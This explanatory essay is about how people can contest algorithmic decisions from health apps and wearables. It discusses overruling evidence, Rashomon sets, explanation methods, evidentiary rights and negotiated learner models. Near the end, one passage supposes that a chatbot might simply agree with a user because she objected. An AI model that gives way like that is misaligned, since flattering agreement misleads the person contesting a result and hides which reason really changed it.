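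Correcting the data removes the flag, but it doesn't show that Ruth is well. If the scores are calibrated, about 41 of every 100 people who score 0.41 are depressed.

### Evidence the app never had

The app does not use the interview as a feature. Freiesleben and colleagues call additional features E "overruling evidence" if taking them into account would change the correct decision, so that d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e). Ruth can accept that 0.62 was a fair estimate from her sleep and movement, and still say it no longer holds now that a clinician has interviewed her. She is relying on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947 and which says that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

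Bayes' rule shows how strong the new evidence has to be. A calibrated score of 0.62 means the odds that Ruth is depressed are 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.63 to 1. To bring her below the 50% threshold, the evidence must be less than about 0.61 times as likely if she is depressed as if she isn't. Suppose the interview clears 90% of people who are not depressed and wrongly clears 10% of those who are, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the sensor data. If it clears Ruth, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.9, or about 0.11, and her probability of being depressed falls to about 15%. A letter from a friend who finds her cheerful might have a ratio of 0.8, since many depressed people seem cheerful to their friends. That would leave her probability at about 57%, above the threshold.

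Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often on average, provided that the probability estimates are perfect. This is true for a threshold of 0.5, but at some other thresholds a service that considers more evidence may mislabel more people. For example, suppose a screening service flags anyone whose probability of depression is above 0.1. Of 100 people, 5 are depressed, but the sensors can't tell them from the rest. Everyone therefore has a probability of 0.05, so the service flags nobody and is wrong about 5 people. A questionnaire then shows that the 5 are all in a group of 25, each of whom now has a probability of 0.2. The service flags all 25 and is wrong about 20 of them. This is still an improvement by the service's own standard, because a threshold of 0.1 implies that missing one depressed person is as bad as nine false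 alarms.

For Ruth, the interview is the best evidence of the three, because it comes closest to establishing whether she is depressed. Someone who contests a prediction has no equivalent evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who looks certain to default but later wins the lottery. The refusal was wrong, but no evidence available at the time could have shown that.

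Ruth can use the interview without knowing how the model works, but she needs to know what kinds of data it used so that she can show the interview adds new information. She also needs a person to send the clinician's report to. The company probably has no model that can combine such a report with its sensor data, so Ruth has to explain why the interview should change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues expect disputes like this to end in negotiation. They think decision makers should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or the case is uncertain.

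### Models that disagree

Some of the choices developers make when training a model have good reasons behind them, others follow convention, and a few are arbitrary, such as the starting number for a random process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

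Freiesleben and colleagues use the disagreement to calculate a minimum chance of error:

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min(share of models that flag, share that don't) = min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

At least four of the ten models are wrong about Ruth. If her true features warrant a flag, the four that cleared her are wrong, and if they don't, the six that flagged her are wrong.

The 0.4 is the chance of error for a model picked at random from the set, not the chance that Ruth is well. It is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten models. The formula also ignores whether her app agrees with most of the models. The minimum would be 0.1 whether nine of the ten had cleared her or nine had flagged her, but she would have a much better complaint if nine had cleared her. She should therefore see the full split, and preferably the scores. Scores between 0.45 and 0.55 suggest a borderline case, while scores spread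 from 0.1 to 0.9 suggest that the company doesn't know how to judge people like her.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded features are correct, and Ruth's are not. The company should correct her recorded nights and run all ten models again before anyone relies on the split.

Only the company can produce this evidence, and it could choose models that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the set to be a random sample of plausible, high-performing models, chosen without reference to the person's features. They say multiplicity can be grounds for reversing a decision. A split of six to four seems a better reason for sending Ruth to a clinician, or changing her label to "uncertain", than for declaring that she isn't depressed.

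### Why explanations fall short

Ruth is more likely to get an explanation from the app than to get any of this evidence. Many writers have hoped that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when common sense is right, the comparison usually proves only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like the person's.

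In one of their examples, from a set of German credit records, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. They had looked for the most striking case, and the model was poor, right 68% of the time in data where 70% of the applicants were good risks. Still, if two such similar loans deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. The mistake could be the approval, in which case the applicant has no grounds for overturning the refusal.

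An artificial model proves the general point. Suppose a person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of depression equals x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Someone at x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and no flag, which is correct. Someone at x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a flag, which is wrong. A counterfactual explanation would show the first person this abrupt change, and they could rightly say that both people should get the same result, but the model's mistake is about the second person.

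Feature weights are even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weight to each feature. For someone at x = 0.6 in the artificial model, the weight is −2, although a higher x should raise the score. The weight describes the model perfectly and shows that its estimates are off. But the true probability is 0.6 and the model's estimate is 0.8, so the flag is correct, as are the decisions about everyone whose x is within 0.1 of theirs.

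Anchors, a third kind of explanation, identify conditions that guarantee the model's decision. In the credit data, one model refused everyone who had a low rating for their current account and wanted a loan for more than about 31 months. Someone might object that good savings are enough to justify a long loan, and ten people in the training data had good savings and met the anchor's conditions. If the objection is right, the model is wrong about those ten, but not necessarily about the person who received the explanation. If that person has good savings, the savings rule alone proves the refusal wrong, and the anchor adds little.

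Common sense can also be mistaken. Ruth might think that more sleep should always lower her score, but sleeping too much can be a symptom of depression. Nearly every model makes some mistakes on cases similar to any given person's, so finding one is a reason to look further but not much of a reason to overturn the result.

### Asking the model more than once

Huang and Grote also doubt that a single explanation will help most people, because what a person needs depends on what went wrong. But they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, so a weak sign of error is more useful under their definition.

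A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. An applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white can object to the decision whether or not he was the best candidate. In other cases a counterfactual isn't enough. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder who failed a personality test, would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and didn't affect his work. In medicine it is often harder to say which features a model shouldn't use. Age and sex, for example, are usually unacceptable reasons for refusing someone a job, but they can be good evidence of a disease.

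A model can also be accurate for most people but fail for someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have put him at lower risk if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. This is a good reason for a review, but it may not change the result. Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may still be at high risk even if the model's reason was wrong.

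The third case is a simple data error. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. Ruth could likewise be shown the record of her nights and asked the same question.

Any decision has many true counterfactuals, and a company can choose to disclose the harmless ones. "If you had a PhD, you would have got the job" may be true but of no use to someone who suspects discrimination. Changing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but would still have failed if only her sex or only her race had been different. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations to check.

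Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to query a model several times with their own counterfactuals. Ruth could enter how she actually slept, then test whether her shift work or her age made the difference. Replacing false values with true ones gives her the strong argument that the result was based on wrong data. She can also learn what affects the score by entering values that were never true of her, but this usually proves only that the model makes an error in a similar case.

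Queries would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Users might also waste their queries. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about her own life but can't explain her headache, because she doesn't know which details matter until a doctor asks. They suggest giving users a summary of the features the model relies on most and, as Vredenburgh also proposed, help from an expert.

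### What patients need to know

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm start from what a patient might reasonably want to challenge, and list 13 pieces of information under four headings.

| What patients may contest | Information they need |
|---|---|
| Use of their data | The types of data and their sources |
| Bias | The data the system learned from, who labelled them, and the tests for bias |
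| Performance | The system's accuracy, the tests behind that figure, the key inputs for this diagnosis, the alternative diagnoses and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration |
| Division of labour | The part that AI played, the part that health professionals played, and who is responsible |

The hospital would have to tell every patient that a clinician had used advice from AI, but give the rest of this information only to those who contested it. None of it requires a simpler or less accurate model, because most of the items concern how people built, tested and used the system. The costs come from collecting the information and training staff to explain it. Ploug and Holm think patients should also be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis, but these patients would need different information, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data.

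The list would only partly help Ruth. She would learn that the app used sleep data from her watch, but she might not learn that it had counted several nights as sleepless unless those nights were among the key inputs. No item covers how other models would have judged her. The item on reconsideration is more useful because she would know in advance whether the company would accept a clinical interview.

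In a later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2021) define 14 requirements under the same four headings. They also argue that the right itself must rest on moral values, protect patients effectively and be proportionate to the burdens on other people. It must also be an application of a general right to contest medical decisions, so the use of software doesn't create an entirely new kind of claim.

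Ploug and Holm have since become more critical of technical explanations. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current methods mostly tell patients which features matter to a system in general. A patient may instead want to know why she has disease X and not disease Y, which her neighbour had with the same symptoms. Doctors can usually answer because they diagnose by comparing possible explanations, which most AI systems don't do. The patient may also get an explanation that has been simplified twice, first with a technical method and again in the consulting room.

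This criticism is less fair to counterfactuals, which start from one person's data. But Ploug and Holm are right that patients ask for different things. Some want to know how certain a diagnosis is before they make a big decision. Others are surprised by it, or suspect that something has gone wrong. A suspicious patient may need to know who developed the system and whether they had a conflict of interest, which she can't learn from feature weights. A general explanation can still help her by accident. If the doctor says that a certain test result is important to the system's diagnoses, and she has never had that test, she has a good reason to contest the diagnosis.

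### Second opinions and refusals

Patients can also ask someone else to judge their case. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that patients have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm, and that AI will inevitably harm some of them through errors and bias. Withholding consent or refusing AI can prevent the harm, but it doesn't correct the errors or bias, and patients lose the benefits of the technology. A second opinion lets them keep those benefits and challenge the result. Ploug and Holm see no compelling reason against second opinions and conclude that health services should provide them.

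Doctors make mistakes too, but they can reconsider, whereas a "locked" model, which no longer learns, will always give the same result for the same data. This is part of the case for a special right when AI is used. Doctors may also rely on the software too much or lose the skills to question it. The second opinion must therefore come from elsewhere, though Ploug and Holm would accept another AI system if it were truly independent.

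An independent second opinion may be hard to get. Ruth's ten models are not independent because the company trained them all in the same way. Even a competitor's app might share their faults if both companies had used the same depression questionnaire to label their training data. And if the two apps disagreed, Ruth would still not know which was right. The interview is better because it uses different evidence. A second opinion also takes time, so it is easier to arrange for depression than for a stroke, and someone has to decide who will pay for it.

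Patients can prevent an automated result by refusing the use of AI, though this doesn't overturn a result already made. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse on three grounds: the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concerns about AI's effects on society. A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but rejects a defence based on rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This objection is good because competent patients don't normally have to prove that their reasons for refusing treatment are rational.

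Ploug has continued to argue for these rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a commentary, with Ploug as lead author, that calls for patients to have the right to receive an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and get a second opinion.

### A right to evidence

A person can also know exactly why a decision went against her but have no way to test whether the reason is true. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, considers this the neglected problem and proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people verify the inputs, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test how the system responds to changes. Stewart accepts that people would also need somewhere to take this evidence, clear standards for judging it, and a remedy if they win.

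Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Plaintiffs who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. The four plaintiffs who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

The gap is enormous, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if everyone had access. Stewart warns that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and that strong cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win. The coding is also partly circular. Stewart, the only coder, settled borderline cases by asking whether the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such plaintiffs were more likely to win anyway. The cases are more useful for illustrating how hard it is to win without evidence than for estimating how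 much having it helps.

Under the proposal, a person could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 altered versions of her data to the model that scored her. She would see the scores but not the model's internal workings. If an irrelevant change reversed the outcome or changed her score a lot, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71.

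Stewart also considers changes of wording, such as from "anxiety" to "anxiety symptoms". If both phrases are true of a patient but the system gives a different result for each, it has made a mistake about her, not just about someone similar. She still can't tell which result is wrong, so Stewart is right to treat the discrepancy as grounds for an appeal but not for automatic reversal.

Fifty queries could also produce many false alarms. If each harmless change had an independent 5% chance of reversing a borderline result, someone who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one reversal. A reviewer should therefore ask how many changes the person tried, as well as what the most striking one did.

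### What disclosure costs

Companies worry that access will reveal trade secrets or teach people to manipulate the results. Huang and Grote add that manipulation is easier for people who are already privileged, so it could increase inequality. A user who learned how to avoid being flagged by a depression app might also miss help she needed. Stewart thinks query limits would make large-scale manipulation difficult, and proposes that only licensed representatives be allowed to test systems such as fraud detection. Organisations could also cheat by making a model behave well in tests and differently in use, as some car makers did with emissions. Regulators would have to run unannounced tests to catch this.

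The burden on users is harder to remove. In housing, trained testers usually check for discrimination, rather than the people looking for a home. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services, plain-language reports and standard sets of queries that run on request. From experience with credit reports and data requests, Stewart expects only a small share of people to use the right, and estimates that the testing systems would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment. Nobody has yet tested that estimate on a health service.

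Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training several models and answering every submission could be expensive, but suggest that an organisation that can't support people in contesting its decisions should perhaps not automate them. That is reasonable for refusals of care, but too strict for a private mood label. The cheapest measure, and the one that would help Ruth soonest, is to show her the record of her nights before calculating the score. The company already has that record, and if she had seen it, she could have told them that the watch was on the bedside table.

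## Designs that let people negotiate a result

In a negotiation, the person and the system each present reasons or evidence, and the result can change. A simple form would be to show Ruth the record of her nights before the app scores her. Designers have built more elaborate forms since the 1990s, mostly for students. Researchers whose software judged psychotherapists later proposed making contestability a principle of interface design.

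### A score for empathy

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) describes CORE-MI, a tool for assessing and training therapists in motivational interviewing. In this style of counselling, the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. Supervisors normally have to listen to recordings to judge how well a therapist does this, so most therapists get little feedback. CORE-MI records the session, and its software sorts the therapist's remarks into those that fit the method, such as open questions, and those that don't, such as unsolicited advice. It then calculates several scores, including one for empathy.

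A therapist might reasonably object to a low empathy score from a computer, especially if her employer can see it. Hirsch and colleagues wanted therapists to be able to trace a score back to the remarks it was based on, ask questions about it and record their disagreement. They also recommended trying such a tool first with experts in places that welcome criticism, and watching for patterns of error across many sessions. These are good ways to find mistakes, but none requires anyone to change the score, so a low score could stay in a therapist's file even after she proved that the software had mistaken a reflection for advice.

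People also have to be willing to object. Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, showed 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors their CORE-MI results after a mock session, including the scores, counts of each kind of remark and the recording. Novices seemed willing to accept the evaluation because they thought it was objective, while experienced counsellors were more likely to question results that didn't match their own impression. Some participants had trouble working out what the measures meant, and four worried that workplaces could misuse the tool. The study was small and nobody's job depended on the scores, but it suggests that showing people detailed evidence mostly helps those who already know enough to question a result.

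### Software that argued with students

Teaching software often keeps a "learner model", a record of what a student seems to know. The program infers this from her answers and uses it to choose the next exercise. *Did i Say what i Think i Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes Mr Collins, a language-teaching program that let students see this record and argue about it. The program recorded the student's confidence in her own knowledge alongside its own estimate. The student and the program could each challenge the other, ask for an explanation, offer evidence or suggest a compromise. In a preliminary evaluation, students were willing to inspect the model and challenged it when they disagreed.

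In Mr Collins, students could change their self-assessment whenever they liked, though the program might query the change. They had to negotiate with the program to change its estimate, and if they couldn't agree, it kept both views. In *Negotiated Learner Models for Today*, Bull and Vatrapu describe how other programs dealt with a deadlock. EER-Tutor, which taught database design, set the student a question and updated the model according to her answer. xOLM let the student's challenge succeed, while EI-OSM left the decision to a teacher.

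A test question is a fair way to settle whether a student can design a database, because she can demonstrate the skill immediately. It also limits how much she can change the result by persistence alone. *The Potential for Chatbots in Negotiated Learner Modelling* (Kerly and Bull, 2006) sets out detailed rules for such a dispute, using four levels of knowledge. The program can move its estimate one level towards the student's without evidence, but it does not raise her to "excellent" unless she takes a test. A compromise sets both estimates to the midpoint, and if every option fails, the student and the program keep different estimates.

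Chatbots of the time could not do this reliably, so a researcher secretly played the part, using about 350 prepared replies. Eleven final-year students used the system for at least 20 minutes each. They started 29 of the negotiations and the supposed chatbot started 20. Seven students said its arguments frequently convinced them, and ten said they always challenged it when they disagreed, or would. Only three liked it when it disagreed with them, while seven liked it when it agreed. But one student wrote, "I liked that it wasn't just agreeing with me all the time."

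In *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, Mabbott and Bull let students edit the program's record of what they knew, try to persuade the program to change it, or negotiate. Many were more comfortable leaving the final say to the program than having direct control. That makes sense for students who doubt their own grasp of programming, but it gives less reason to think people would want a watch to have the final say on whether they were happy.

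Judy Kay, a computer scientist in Sydney, worked on the wider problem of what any personalised system assumes about its user. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), she imagines a woman named Jane whose electronic newspaper offers her a story about a Flipper film. Jane should be able to find out that the system predicts she will like such films because she rated several of them highly and placed orders with an online service. Kay's group stored the sources of each assumption and how the system interpreted them, so the interface could explain where the assumption came from.

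Kay's strongest reason for this was that users should feel in control, and her method can support both that feeling and actual control. If an app stores the evidence and works out the label only when someone needs it, correcting the evidence changes every later label, whereas if it stores only the label, someone has to find and correct each copy. Inspecting a model takes some effort, though. *How to give the user a sense of control* reports an evaluation of Tutor3, a teaching system that let users change its assumptions about them. Participants could generally understand how it had adapted the material and how to control this, but the study found serious challenges in supporting them.

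### A wedding and a watch

Suppose Nadia wears a stress-tracking watch to her daughter's wedding on Saturday. Her heart pounds during the ceremony at four o'clock, and she dances between six and seven. She is delighted the whole time, but the watch gives her stress scores of up to 82 out of 100 for both hours, and anything above 75 counts as "high stress". The app uses these scores to predict how well she will recover by Monday, and it sends a weekly summary to a health coach employed by her company.

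If Nadia objects, a change could reach any of four places: her screen, the stored record, later predictions and the coach. The table gives a basic version of eight designs, and a company could do more or less than this depending on how careful it is.

| Design | Who has the last word | Screen | Stored record | Later predictions | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The model, using the corrected data | New score | Corrected | Change if the app recalculates them | Needs a new summary |
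| Rate yourself first | Nadia, on how she felt | Her word beside her pulse | Keeps both | Unchanged unless the model uses ratings | Sees her rating only if the app sends it |
| Record a disagreement | Neither side | Label and note | Keeps both | Unchanged | Sees the note only if it travels with the label |
| Adjust within limits | Nadia inside the limits, the company beyond them | Adjusted score | Keeps both | Unchanged unless they use the new score | Depends on which score the app sends |
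| Exchange reasons | Depends on the rule for a deadlock | Agreed label, or both views | Keeps the reasons too | Change if the agreement covers them | Needs a new summary |
| Get a second opinion | Whoever the company's rules name | Both opinions | Keeps both | Unchanged until someone decides | Sees both only if the app sends them |
| Hide the label | Nadia, but only over the screen | No label | Unchanged | Unchanged | Still sees the label |
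| Pass it to a person | The reviewer | Reviewer's decision | Corrected if she wins | Change only if the reviewer can alter them | Hears only if someone tells them |

Correcting an input is the only design that changes predictions almost automatically, and even then someone has to recalculate Monday's forecast. With most of the designs, the coach may still have the original label. A company that added one of them to its app could truthfully say that users can challenge their scores, even if the version that matters to other people stays the same.

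### Correcting an input

Nadia can tell the app that she was dancing between six and seven. If the model is supposed to exclude exercise, it can leave out that hour and recalculate the score. This is the same kind of objection as Ruth's about the watch on her bedside table, and the company has little reason to resist it.

During the ceremony, however, the watch accurately recorded that her pulse was high and that she was sitting still. The mistake lies in inferring "stress" from a fast pulse. An app that accepts only corrections to its data would reject her better complaint, which is about that inference.

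The app should also keep a history of corrections, recording the old value, the new value and the date, and use the new value in its calculations. If it overwrites the original entry, nobody can later check whether the dancing explained the score or whether Nadia marks every bad hour as exercise. Letting her query the model with altered inputs, as Huang and Grote propose, would help her find a mistake but would not by itself correct the record.

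### Rating yourself first

The experiments on false emotional feedback are a good reason to ask Nadia how she feels before showing her a label. If the app asks only when her pulse rises, though, she will soon learn that the question means the watch has detected something. Asking at random moments as well would make the question less of a hint, but it would also interrupt her more often.

Children have used a design like this in science lessons. Kerly and Bull later built a real chatbot for CALMsystem, a program for pupils aged 10 and 11. When children first used the program, they had to rate their confidence in every topic. It stored these ratings separately from its own estimates, so children could compare the two. Each estimate was a number between 0 and 1, displayed as "low", "moderate", "good" or "high".

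In a trial with 25 children, those who could discuss the model improved the accuracy of their self-assessments more than those who could only look at it, though both groups improved. That is encouraging for science, where further questions can show who was right. The same result from a stress watch would be harder to interpret. If Nadia's ratings moved closer to the watch's scores over a month, she might have become more aware of her body or started to believe the watch.

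When the app displays a feeling, it should use the user's own rating. If she rates herself "delighted" at a wedding, the app could show that alongside her heart rate of 118. Whether to train the model on her ratings as well is a separate choice. The model might learn that her pulse often rises when she is enjoying company, but a few ratings from one wedding are weak evidence for that.

### Recording a disagreement

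Nadia could leave the label in place and add a note: "This was my daughter's wedding. I was happy." The Mr Collins system similarly kept two incompatible views. Keeping both views suits disputes that no one can settle, because it doesn't require agreement.

The note is most useful when someone else uses the result. If the note is shared with the label, the coach will see that Nadia disputes the label and may ask her about it. If the note stays in the app, the coach sees only two hours of high stress. A system could also attach the note but still let an automatic rule act on the label, for example by sending Nadia an invitation to a stress workshop, without anyone having considered her objection.

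If hundreds of wearers add notes disputing "high stress" at weddings, concerts and football matches, developers have good evidence that the wording is wrong, even if they can't confirm any single case. Hirsch and colleagues' advice to watch for patterns of error would apply here.

### Adjusting within limits

People seem much readier to accept an imperfect prediction if they can change it a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how 20 real high-school students had done on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model had the same facts, and all participants learned that its predictions were wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. They had to choose between using their own forecasts and the model's, and earned more for accurate ones.

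In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32% chose to use a model's forecasts when they could not change them. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In an online study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than the limit on average, by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.33 when it was 2.

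A third study, with 818 people, had two rounds. After the first, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and they rated the model more highly relative to themselves. Limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles satisfied people about as much as setting no limit. In the second round, people who chose to adjust within the limit were wrong by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. The model alone did about as well as limited adjustment, at 18.2. People often made individual forecasts worse, but they gained more by using the model than they lost by adjusting its forecasts.

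In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions, though they had trouble reproducing earlier results. Letting people choose the training algorithm also helped, but letting them choose the model's inputs did not. Giving people control over both the training process and the predictions was no better than giving them control over one.

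We can't infer from these experiments how the app should treat Nadia, because their participants were judging strangers and had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues say that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people do have such information. Nadia has it, because she knows how she felt. If the app limited adjustments to 10 points, she could reduce her score only from 82 to 72, and the app would then describe the happiest hour of her year as "medium stress".

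Limits on how far people can change a result make more sense for quantities such as hours of sleep, where both the person and the device have some evidence, but they can still be too tight. In Spina and colleagues' insomnia trial, participants' own estimates of their sleep were on average about 39 minutes lower than the Fitbit's. If an app let people change the night's total by only half an hour, the average participant could not have entered her own estimate.

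A company could also use these findings to win people's acceptance by offering an adjustment too small to change any label, since a two-point adjustment was almost as popular as a ten-point one. Such a control would have some effect, unlike the placebo slider for social media feeds, but using it wouldn't count as contesting a result.

### Exchanging reasons

Bull and Al-Shanfari (2015), in *Negotiating Individual Learner Models in Contexts of Peer Assessment and Group Learning*, give an example of a structured dialogue. A student thinks her score for multiplying matrices should be higher. The program replies that in her last five attempts she used a method meant for adding them. She answers that she has since discussed the topic with other students, and the program gives her a new problem to solve. In another example, the student cites a group discussion as evidence, and the program replies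 that the discussion took place five days ago, while she took her latest quiz yesterday and it was easy.

Each reply gives the student something specific to dispute. She can say that the program misread her attempts, that her knowledge has changed, or that the quiz should count for less. Bull and Al-Shanfari's system gave more weight to recent work by default, and teachers could change the weights of particular activities. The researchers were still developing the negotiation part, so the dialogues illustrate a design and do not record what real students did.

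Several of these programs borrowed a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished a claim, the data behind it, and the "warrant", which is the reason the data support the claim. A warrant may itself need supporting evidence, or "backing". In Nadia's case, the watch's claim is that she was stressed, and the data are her pulse and her lack of movement. The warrant is that a high pulse at rest indicates stress, and the backing might be laboratory studies in which people gave speeches or did mental arithmetic. Nadia can accept the data and the studies but deny that a high pulse at rest indicates stress at a wedding.

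#### Arguments that attack one another

Computer scientists can calculate which claims survive such a dispute. They usually start from a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which represents each argument as a point and each "attack" as an arrow from one argument to another. The calculation uses only the pattern of arrows, not what the arguments are about.

Take four arguments about the ceremony:

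- A: Nadia was stressed at ten past four, because her pulse was high.
- B: Her pulse was high because she was dancing.
- C: The motion sensor recorded no dancing at ten past four.
- D: At five past four, before seeing any label, she entered "delighted".

B and D attack A, and C attacks B. The cautious way to decide is to accept every argument that nobody has attacked, reject whatever those arguments attack, and then accept anything whose attackers have all been rejected. The result changes as people add arguments:

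| Arguments so far | Accepted | Is A accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A, B | B | No |
| A, B, C | A, C | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | C, D | No |

Let S be the set of arguments accepted so far, and let F(S) be the set of all arguments whose attackers are each attacked by some member of S. The calculation starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. With all four arguments, F(∅) = {C, D} and F({C, D}) = {C, D}, so the calculation stops, and no accepted argument supports the label "stressed".

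This lets Nadia win without retraining the model, and she can see exactly which argument decided the result. She can also see that her dancing was a good argument for half past six but a poor one for ten past four. But the calculation doesn't check whether any premise is true, and someone must first decide which arguments attack which others.

The company might add argument E, "A person can be delighted and stressed at the same time." If E attacks D and nobody answers it, A is accepted again. E is a fair point, because mothers at weddings are often both. It would be sensible to ask Nadia whether she was also stressed, and to treat her answer as a new argument. A system that let the company add E but gave her no way to reply would be unfair, even if it looked rigorous.

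If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the cautious method accepts neither. The app could then report a raised pulse and leave the cause undecided. Other methods give arguments different strengths, so a careful clinical interview might outweigh a hurried tap on the screen, but someone has to choose those strengths.

Leofante and colleagues argue in *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that methods like these suit contestable systems, which must assess people's objections and revise their own decisions. Language models could supply the arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models*, Freedman and colleagues had a model produce arguments for and against a claim, then used a formal method to reach a verdict. People can contest the verdict by challenging the arguments. The approach was tested on fact-checking, so its value for disputes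 about health is still a guess.

A modern chatbot could also hold the conversation that Kerly and Bull's researcher had to fake. But it might agree with Nadia just because she objected, whereas a formal structure would at least record which reason changed the result.

### A second opinion

A second device used to check the watch may share the watch's fault, just as Ruth's ten models might share one. A chest strap would probably confirm that Nadia's pulse was high during the ceremony, but if its app used the same rule as the watch, it would also label her as stressed.

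Nadia would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as her diary or the account of her husband, who sat next to her. A design for second opinions therefore needs to record what each opinion relies on and have a rule for settling disagreements, or the app will end up with two labels and no result. For a passing feeling, Nadia's own answer can settle it. If months of high scores and poor sleep made someone wonder about depression, it would be better for a clinician to decide.

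### Hiding a label

Turning off the stress score is quick, and Nadia doesn't have to prove anything. It may be the best choice for someone who gets anxious about the scores. But of the eight designs, it changes the least. Unless otherwise stated in the app, the score may still lower her predicted recovery and reach the coach. She could be worse off than before, because the coach would see a score that she no longer sees.

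A switch that didn't mislead users would offer separate choices: to stop showing the score, stop calculating it, delete the old scores, and stop sharing them. Some people may need to make these choices in advance, because they can hardly be expected to argue about whether a score is warranted in the middle of a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity* argues that people in severe mental distress need AI support that is easier to interpret than an ordinary chatbot and that encourages them to reflect on its output instead of accepting it as an instruction. It also suggests adapting advance directives, which let psychiatric patients set out their wishes while they are well. A user of a mood app could decide on a good day that she doesn't want to see a risk label late at night, and choose whom the app should contact instead.

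### Passing the case to a person

When a dispute can't be settled within the app, someone else has to decide. Bull and Vatrapu would have a teacher do this. In their Next-TELL system, students could enter their own assessments and point to evidence, such as a spreadsheet of holiday costs, but these entries overrode other data only if the teacher agreed. The teacher could also explain that the evidence was good but carried little weight, or that later work had superseded it. Teachers who looked at an earlier system, EI-OSM, had mixed reactions to claims without evidence, though they thought such claims could usefully start a conversation.

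A teacher knows the student and the subject, but nobody at Nadia's watch company has comparable knowledge. A support agent can check whether the sensor worked but didn't see what happened at the wedding. Her doctor knows more about her but can't edit the company's records. A useful handover would give the reviewer Nadia's account along with the data, and the power to change the score and notify the coach.

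People want this kind of review for serious decisions. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also thought human review with participation was the fairest, partly because it seemed most likely to lead to a favourable outcome and to someone properly understanding their situation.

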